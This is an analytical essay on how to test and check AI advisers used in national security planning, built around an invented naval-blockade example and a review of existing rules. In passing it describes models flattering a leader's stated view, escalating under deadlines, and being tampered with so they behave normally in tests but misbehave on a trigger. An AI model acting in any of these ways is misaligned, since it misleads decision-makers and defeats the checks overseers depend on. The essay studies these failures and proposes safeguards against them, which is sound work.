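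Russia has been more deliberate, according to speakers at FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). A network of sites known as Pravda, which presents itself as local news in more than 80 countries, had published about seven million articles and seemed designed to reach AI systems. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and about one answer in five cited Russian state media. The share rose as the questions became more slanted, so a leader who asks a loaded question may get foreign propaganda that supports its premise.

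FDD, a hawkish think tank, reported that 52 per cent of answers about three conflicts in its own test cited state-aligned propaganda. Both figures count citations, which do not show that the model treated the source as reliable or repeated its claims. An analyst might cite Russian television to report what the Kremlin says. Google's Gemini did well in both tests and ChatGPT did badly.

Developers can filter the worst material out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed known disinformation sites and also filtered Russian text on certain subjects, because Russian law punishes anyone who publishes another view on them. Filtering has a drawback for national security, because a model trained without Russian propaganda may be more accurate about the war but worse at predicting how Russians will react to it. Labelling the material would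 keep that information, and Bodnar prefers labels or a lower ranking in search results to removal. Either way, the supplier has to decide which governments to distrust, and a country without its own AI industry has to accept a foreign company's decisions.

### Courts, secret polls and official secrecy

Democracies have more ways to discover that an adviser is slanted. Journalists can test public versions of a model, rival companies can advertise a better one, and researchers can publish embarrassing results without being imprisoned. A court made the government defend its treatment of Anthropic, found its reasons inadequate and published them. Voters can also remove a leader after a failed war, even if they never learn what the AI said.

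Autocracies also have ways to correct what their rulers are told. Farrell notes that they run secret opinion polls and set up petition systems, so that rulers can learn about discontent without letting discontented people learn about one another. They can also use the uncensored data that freer countries produce. These methods can work well enough, and China's Communist Party has governed since 1949 despite heavy censorship. But the ruler controls all of them, and officials who report bad news from a secret poll run the same risks as anyone else who brings bad news. Egorov and Sonin argue that rulers who have more to fear from losing power tend to choose loyalty over competence. The people who check the AI may therefore not be very good at it.

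Secrecy makes the two systems more alike on matters of war. Outside researchers cannot test a classified model on classified files, and Anthropic itself could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Records of a president's conversations with an AI would normally stay closed for at least five years after the president left office. Judges are also reluctant to interfere. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued, partly because the country was in an active conflict.

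Even so, secrecy does not remove every check. Congress's intelligence committees can question officials behind closed doors, and inspectors general can examine secret work, as the Pentagon's did with Douglas Feith's group. Sources can also talk to the press, as they did when they told CNN about the false report on the Chinese ship. But most of these checks operate after the decision. The California judgment came six months to the day after the ban, when the war with Iran had already lasted almost as long. A democracy is therefore more likely to discover that its leader's AI adviser was slanted, but perhaps not much more likely to do so in time.

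### Accuracy at a lower price

A leader who wants accurate advice can still get it despite these influences, and AI has made it much cheaper. A dictator who once needed a secret polling operation can now run a foreign open model on a private computer, without telling the security service what he or she wants to know. Asking the same question in two languages, or of an American and a Chinese model, costs almost nothing. Agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same text, but the leader can investigate any point on which the answers differ widely.

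AI could also make human advisers more honest by making their reports easier to check. Suppose an official gains one unit of favour by slanting a report unnoticed and loses five if the leader finds out. Slanting then benefits the official only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. A leader could never have commissioned a second opinion on every report, but an AI could compare them all with other evidence, and in this example it would need to catch only slightly more than one in six slanted reports. The leader would have to punish officials for slanting reports and not for bringing bad news, the opposite of what Saddam Hussein did.

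This is a good reply to the claim that AI must deepen an autocrat's delusions. It is most convincing about foreign affairs, where outsiders have published a great deal, and less convincing about the state of the leader's own army, which outsiders may know only from the same false reports the leader receives. It also depends on the leader wanting to know the truth, and Saddam, who banned studying the American press, did not. AI has also made flattery easier to get.

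## What should be shown before AI advice is trusted in national security planning?

An AI adviser can fail in several ways, and a test for one will usually miss the others. Tests for flattery do not measure calibration, and a model can pass tests for both and still repeat a false record. Governments therefore need to check the adviser before anyone relies on it, each time a planner uses it, and afterwards.

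An invented example can illustrate all of them. A hostile state has seized an island from an American ally, and the president has said on television that a naval blockade would soon force the hostile state to withdraw. A military planner types: "The president is confident that a blockade will work. Assess whether it will succeed." The AI adviser puts the chance of success at 70 per cent because that state imports most of its fuel by sea. The estimate might reflect the evidence or the president's stated confidence.

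### Tests before use

Testers can check whether the president's apparent preference changes an AI's advice by running the same request many times with the same file and varying only that preference. They should also state each time that the president has seen nothing beyond the file, because an honest adviser could otherwise treat the president's opinion as weak evidence.

| What the request says about the president | Chance of success, first version | Chance of success, after retraining |
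|---|---|---|
| Expects the blockade to work | 70% | 48% |
| Nothing | 50% | 46% |
| Expects the blockade to fail | 34% | 44% |

The first version fails because its estimate moves by 36 points when the president's opinion changes. If single answers typically vary by 10 points from run to run, then with 50 runs of each wording, a gap of more than about 4 points is probably not due to chance. The test costs very little, and there is good evidence that it works because Dubois and Wang both used versions of it to find large differences between models.

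If a model fails, Kwik suggests that developers retrain it on examples in which someone challenges a wrong assumption, or penalise it during training for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Penalising the model requires questions with known answers, so it may teach the model to contradict a false statement about tonnage but not a doubtful one about deterrence.

A model could pass by never changing its mind, so testers should also add real evidence, such as a report that the hostile state has stored a year's supply of fuel. The retrained adviser's estimate then drops from 46 to 20 per cent, and a model that stayed at 46 should fail. Sabotage is harder to catch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and misbehaves only when a trigger appears.

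The retrained adviser may also make honest mistakes. Testers can check its calibration on questions whose answers are now known, preferably ones settled after its training ended. Suppose it forecast 60 cases in which a government faced outside pressure, and each time put the chance of the government giving in at 40 to 50 per cent. If governments gave in in 18 of those cases, the actual rate was 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The planner should then treat the adviser's estimate of 46 per cent as too high.

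A calibration test is weak when there are few comparable cases. An adviser whose 70 per cent forecasts come true only half the time still has a 17 per cent chance of getting seven or more out of ten right. A well-calibrated adviser can also be uninformative. If 40 per cent of pressure campaigns succeed, an adviser that always answers 40 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the planner judge whether a particular campaign will succeed. Its average Brier score is 0.24. An equally well-calibrated adviser that gives 80 per cent to a third of the campaigns and 20 per cent to the others scores 0.16, and lower scores are better. Testers should therefore look at both calibration and Brier scores.

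Neither test covers behaviour in a crisis. GPT-5.2 escalated much more in Payne's games with deadlines, so testers should run each scenario with a deadline and without one. The deadline should have no bearing on whether the plan works. In this example, the testers use a speech that the president has scheduled for that evening, because a deadline such as the hostile state finishing its fortification of the island by midnight would give the president a real reason to act sooner. The adviser recommends a blockade in 15 out of 100 runs without the speech and 55 out of 100 with it, although its estimate of success stays at 46 per cent.

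The agency could then let planners use the adviser for estimates, but not for recommendations when time is short. CSET proposes similar limits, in which commanders decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a system.

Another option is to add standing instructions and test again. Elbaum and Panter found that telling their small model to weigh its objectives against unwanted reactions lowered its average escalation score by 28 per cent. An instruction to think about de-escalation had twice the effect, but it is less suitable for an adviser because it favours one kind of answer in advance. It also slowed escalation without preventing it, with a score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. Crisis tests are the most expensive of the three because people have to write the scenarios, and they miss whatever the writers did not imagine.

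### Asking about the blockade

A loaded question can still mislead an AI adviser that has passed its tests, so the planner doesn't mention the president and defines success as a withdrawal from the island within 90 days. The planner also asks how likely a withdrawal is without a blockade, to see what the blockade adds. This takes a minute or two, and Dubois and colleagues found that neutral questions drew almost no sycophancy. But neutral wording fails if somebody has attached the president's speech to the file.

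CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which nobody has accurate models. The planner therefore asks about each step separately. The adviser puts the chance that the navy can stop nearly all shipping at 85 per cent. If it does, the chance of a severe fuel shortage within 90 days is 60 per cent, and if there is a shortage, the chance that the government withdraws is 50 per cent. Without a shortage, or without a blockade at all, it gives withdrawal a 5 per cent chance. The overall estimate is

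0.85 × 0.6 × 0.5 + (1 − 0.85 × 0.6) × 0.05 ≈ 0.28.

The answer is now 28 per cent, close to what the calibration test suggested. Splitting up a question can make any plan with many steps look hopeless if the adviser forgets other routes to success, such as a coup or a secret deal. The 5 per cent is only a rough allowance for these routes.

The planner then asks for the best evidence on each side. The adviser lists two reasons the blockade might succeed: the country depends on imported fuel, and some past protests over petrol prices made ministers back down. It also lists the country's fuel stocks, a railway from a friendly neighbour, and the chance that a blockade would unite the public behind the government as reasons it might fail. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more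 than asking them to be fair. That is evidence about people, though, and two lists of similar length can make unequal cases look equal. The planner therefore also asks how much the estimate would change if each item were wrong, and learns that the fuel stocks matter most.

Next, the planner traces the figure for those stocks to its source. The adviser has assumed 45 days' supply, citing a finished intelligence report. That report cites a two-year-old diplomatic cable, in which an oil trader said there were "at least 45 days in the ports, and more inland". Somebody, or some software, had left out "at least" and the inland stocks. When the planner restores them, the adviser cuts its estimate of the chance of a severe shortage from 60 to 35 per cent, and its estimate of the chance of success falls from 28 to 18 per cent.

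Tracing a claim to its source takes minutes if planners can open the original directly and days if another agency holds it, so they should start with the claims that matter most. A real citation may still not support the claim, as probably happened with the Chinese ship, so planners have to read the cable itself and not just confirm that it exists.

The planner had also written down an estimate of 35 per cent before opening the adviser's answer, which protects against automation bias. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including making them decide for themselves first. These methods reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did. But the participants liked least the designs that worked best, so a busy staff may soon start writing "50 per cent"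 without thinking. A planner who wants to please the president can slant this first estimate too.

In this case the gap between 35 and 18 per cent leads to a useful argument. The planner had forgotten the inland tanks. The adviser had left out the hostile army, which the planner knows draws on the same fuel and would use it up faster in a crisis. The staff settle on 25 per cent. If they had seen the adviser's figure first, they might never have discussed the army's fuel use.

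A second model from another company, working from the original reports, gives 22 per cent. Both models relied on the oil trader, so their similar estimates could reflect the same error. Consulting a separately built model takes little effort and can expose mistakes peculiar to the first, but satellite images are a better check on a shared source. Many oil tanks have roofs that float on the oil, so the shadows inside show how full the tanks are. The images show large inland stocks.

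The president's copy can then be short: "A blockade is unlikely to make the government withdraw within 90 days. We estimate the chance at 25 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without a blockade. The AI adviser's estimate was 18 per cent. The main uncertainty is how quickly the army would use up the inland fuel."

### After the answer

A log can show how many answers somebody threw away, which the note does not, if it keeps the exact question, the standing instructions, the model's version, the files and every reply. In this case, the log shows that another officer asked the same question nine more times and saved only one reply, which gave 60 per cent. Logging helps against this kind of selection only if somebody outside the officer's chain of command reads the logs. Foreign spies would also want a log of a president's questions, and officials who fear a leak may switch to their private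 phones.

The Pentagon already requires something similar for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September, under which developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it as thoroughly as human-written code, and record which models and versions they used. The instruction does not cover planning advice, such as a paragraph about a blockade, even if the same model wrote it.

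Intelligence agencies can address overconfidence by scoring forecasts. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts accurate and, if anything, too cautious. If the president orders the blockade and the island is still occupied after 90 days, the adviser's 18 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.03 and the planner's original 35 per cent gets 0.12, but one result is far too little to rank them. If the president decides against a blockade, nobody can score the forecast of what it would have done. The staff can still score smaller predictions, such as how much fuel the inland tanks held, but they need time to write questions with clear answers.

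Incident reports help people avoid repeating mistakes. The omission of "at least" did no harm because the planner caught it, so nobody would normally report it. CSET wants each unit to have a responsible AI officer who documents flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, much as the armed services already report accidents. American civil aviation offers a good precedent, since pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence since 1976 to NASA, which does not regulate them. However, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a unit that files none may be careful or may be afraid to report its mistakes.

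The planner may also think that the final note is wrong and that a superior will bury any objection. A protected channel lets the planner send the objection higher without being punished. In July 2021, about two dozen American diplomats in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Their cable reached the secretary of state, and Kabul fell a month later. A channel like this helps objections reach leaders but doesn't make leaders listen to them, and it takes some of a leader's time. It stops working if leaders find quieter ways to punish the people who use it.

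### Three sets of proposals

CSET, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, and Kwik recommend overlapping safeguards, but each concentrates on a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | Changes to the system | Demands on the people using it | Checks and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Settings that staff can adapt as conditions and risks change | Training, with examinations for lethal work | Regular certification of units; records of flaws and user mistakes |
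| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Research on reliability and security; minimum standards for purchases | A named person accountable for each engagement; review of every AI-generated target | Legal reviews, stress tests under time pressure, and logs |
| Kwik | Training that penalises wrong agreement | Training officers to avoid wording that invites agreement | Procedures for catching sycophancy that remains |

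CSET gives commanders the most responsibility. That makes sense for a system that plans supply routes, because a commander will soon find out whether the lorries arrived. It works less well for advice about a war the commander favours, because the commander must then decide whether to trust advice that may be skewed towards their own view.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would put more of the burden on the Pentagon and its suppliers. Their memo is about targeting, so some of its measures need adapting for advice. For example, they want tests of how faithfully a system follows its operators' intent. Such tests guard against sabotage, but a system that passes them could still help a planner make a bad argument for a blockade. They list sycophancy as a separate failure, so they would presumably want a test for that too.

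Kwik deals most directly with yes-men, but an officer who has learned to ask neutral questions can still get a badly calibrated answer. All three are mainly proposals, and none reports a trial in which its full set of safeguards helped a military staff make better decisions.

### Which rules already apply?

The closest existing standard for the blockade note comes from American intelligence. A law passed in 2004, after the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, required someone to be responsible for the integrity of intelligence analysis. The law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which has five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards (Belfer Center, 2024). According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), analysis must be objective, timely, based on all available sources and independent of political considerations. Analysts must consider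 alternatives, describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from assumptions. The directive also defines terms of likelihood as percentage ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent and "probably" means 55 to 80 per cent, so the staff used the right word for 25 per cent.

An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* requires agencies to train their analysts in these rules every year. ODNI's *ICD 505*, a directive on AI, leaves analytic bias to the same rules. Directive 206, in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, covers sourcing. According to MeriTalk, a standard attached to it sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reports. A chatbot's paragraph in a finished intelligence report should therefore meet the same requirements as an analyst's. But the blockade note is a military planning paper, so these rules cover only the intelligence it cites.

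Much also depends on who applies the standards. The standard of political independence protects unwelcome findings, but the CIA also cited it as its reason for withdrawing or revising 19 reports in February 2026. An essay in The Cipher Brief complains that the directive lists relevance to decision-makers only fifth among its nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth of eight pages. Paying more attention to what leaders need would make reports more useful, but staff would have to distinguish that from what leaders want to hear.

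Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it covers weapons, not decision support. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In May the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-hunting machines and missile interceptors, so an update might still not cover AI advice.

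Congress may change some of this. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require systems to keep records of how they select targets and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version proposes a department-wide programme for reporting problems with AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Such a programme would suit the blockade adviser better than a law about weapons.

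None of this was in force by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its bill, the Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees first.

International commitments are narrower still. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a written statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

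Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

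The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's version named no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

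The two presidents did agree to a written joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*. It sets no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The full text, which the Greek site Newsbomb published in translation, does not mention AI.

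Even a binding promise of human control would do little to protect against bad advice. A president who reads a flattering AI assessment and personally orders a blockade or a nuclear strike has kept that promise. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review came closer to addressing the problem, because it promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. But later presidents can replace that policy, and an analyst who approves AI output without reading it would arguably comply with it.

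### Where the safeguards run out

Secrecy makes independent testing difficult. The people cleared to see the blockade file mostly work for the organisation that bought the AI adviser, and some of them will have recommended buying it. The Senate's draft would give more of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which is separate from the branches that buy weapons, but the Arms Control Association reports that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A cheaper improvement would be to let a second agency write the test questions and keep the answers.

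Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. But this check is becoming less reliable because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

War also provides few comparable cases. If historians could agree on ten blockades like the one the president wants, and four had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Larger collections of cases exist for other kinds of fighting. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes an analysis of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 that found force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates useful for determining a battle's outcome. But Gallitelli, an Italian army officer, warns that leadership, morale and the will to fight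 are hard to measure. These factors do much to determine whether a government under blockade gives in.

The available numbers may also have been distorted by yes-men. In Vietnam the American command measured progress by enemy deaths, and units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a survey in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. An AI trained on such figures would reproduce the exaggeration.

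A blockade takes days to organise, which should leave time to check the AI's advice. The full set of checks might take two days, but a planner with only an hour can still write down an estimate before consulting the AI, ask it a neutral question and trace the most important claim to its source. A president who has just been told that missiles are on their way may have a few minutes, which is too short for any of these checks. Only tests carried out beforehand can help with that decision, and an AI adviser that has not passed them should have no part in it.

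Leaders can also bypass the process. The president could ask an ordinary chatbot on a private phone whether the blockade will work, and get the same 70 per cent estimate the planner started with. Staff can make this less tempting by being quick and brief, but they can't prevent it.

The national security adviser could make a good answer slightly harder to ignore by asking the president, before anyone shows him or her the note, how likely success would have to be to justify a blockade. If the president says 50 per cent and then reads 25 per cent in the note, the president can still order the blockade, but will have to explain the change to people who heard the original figure.
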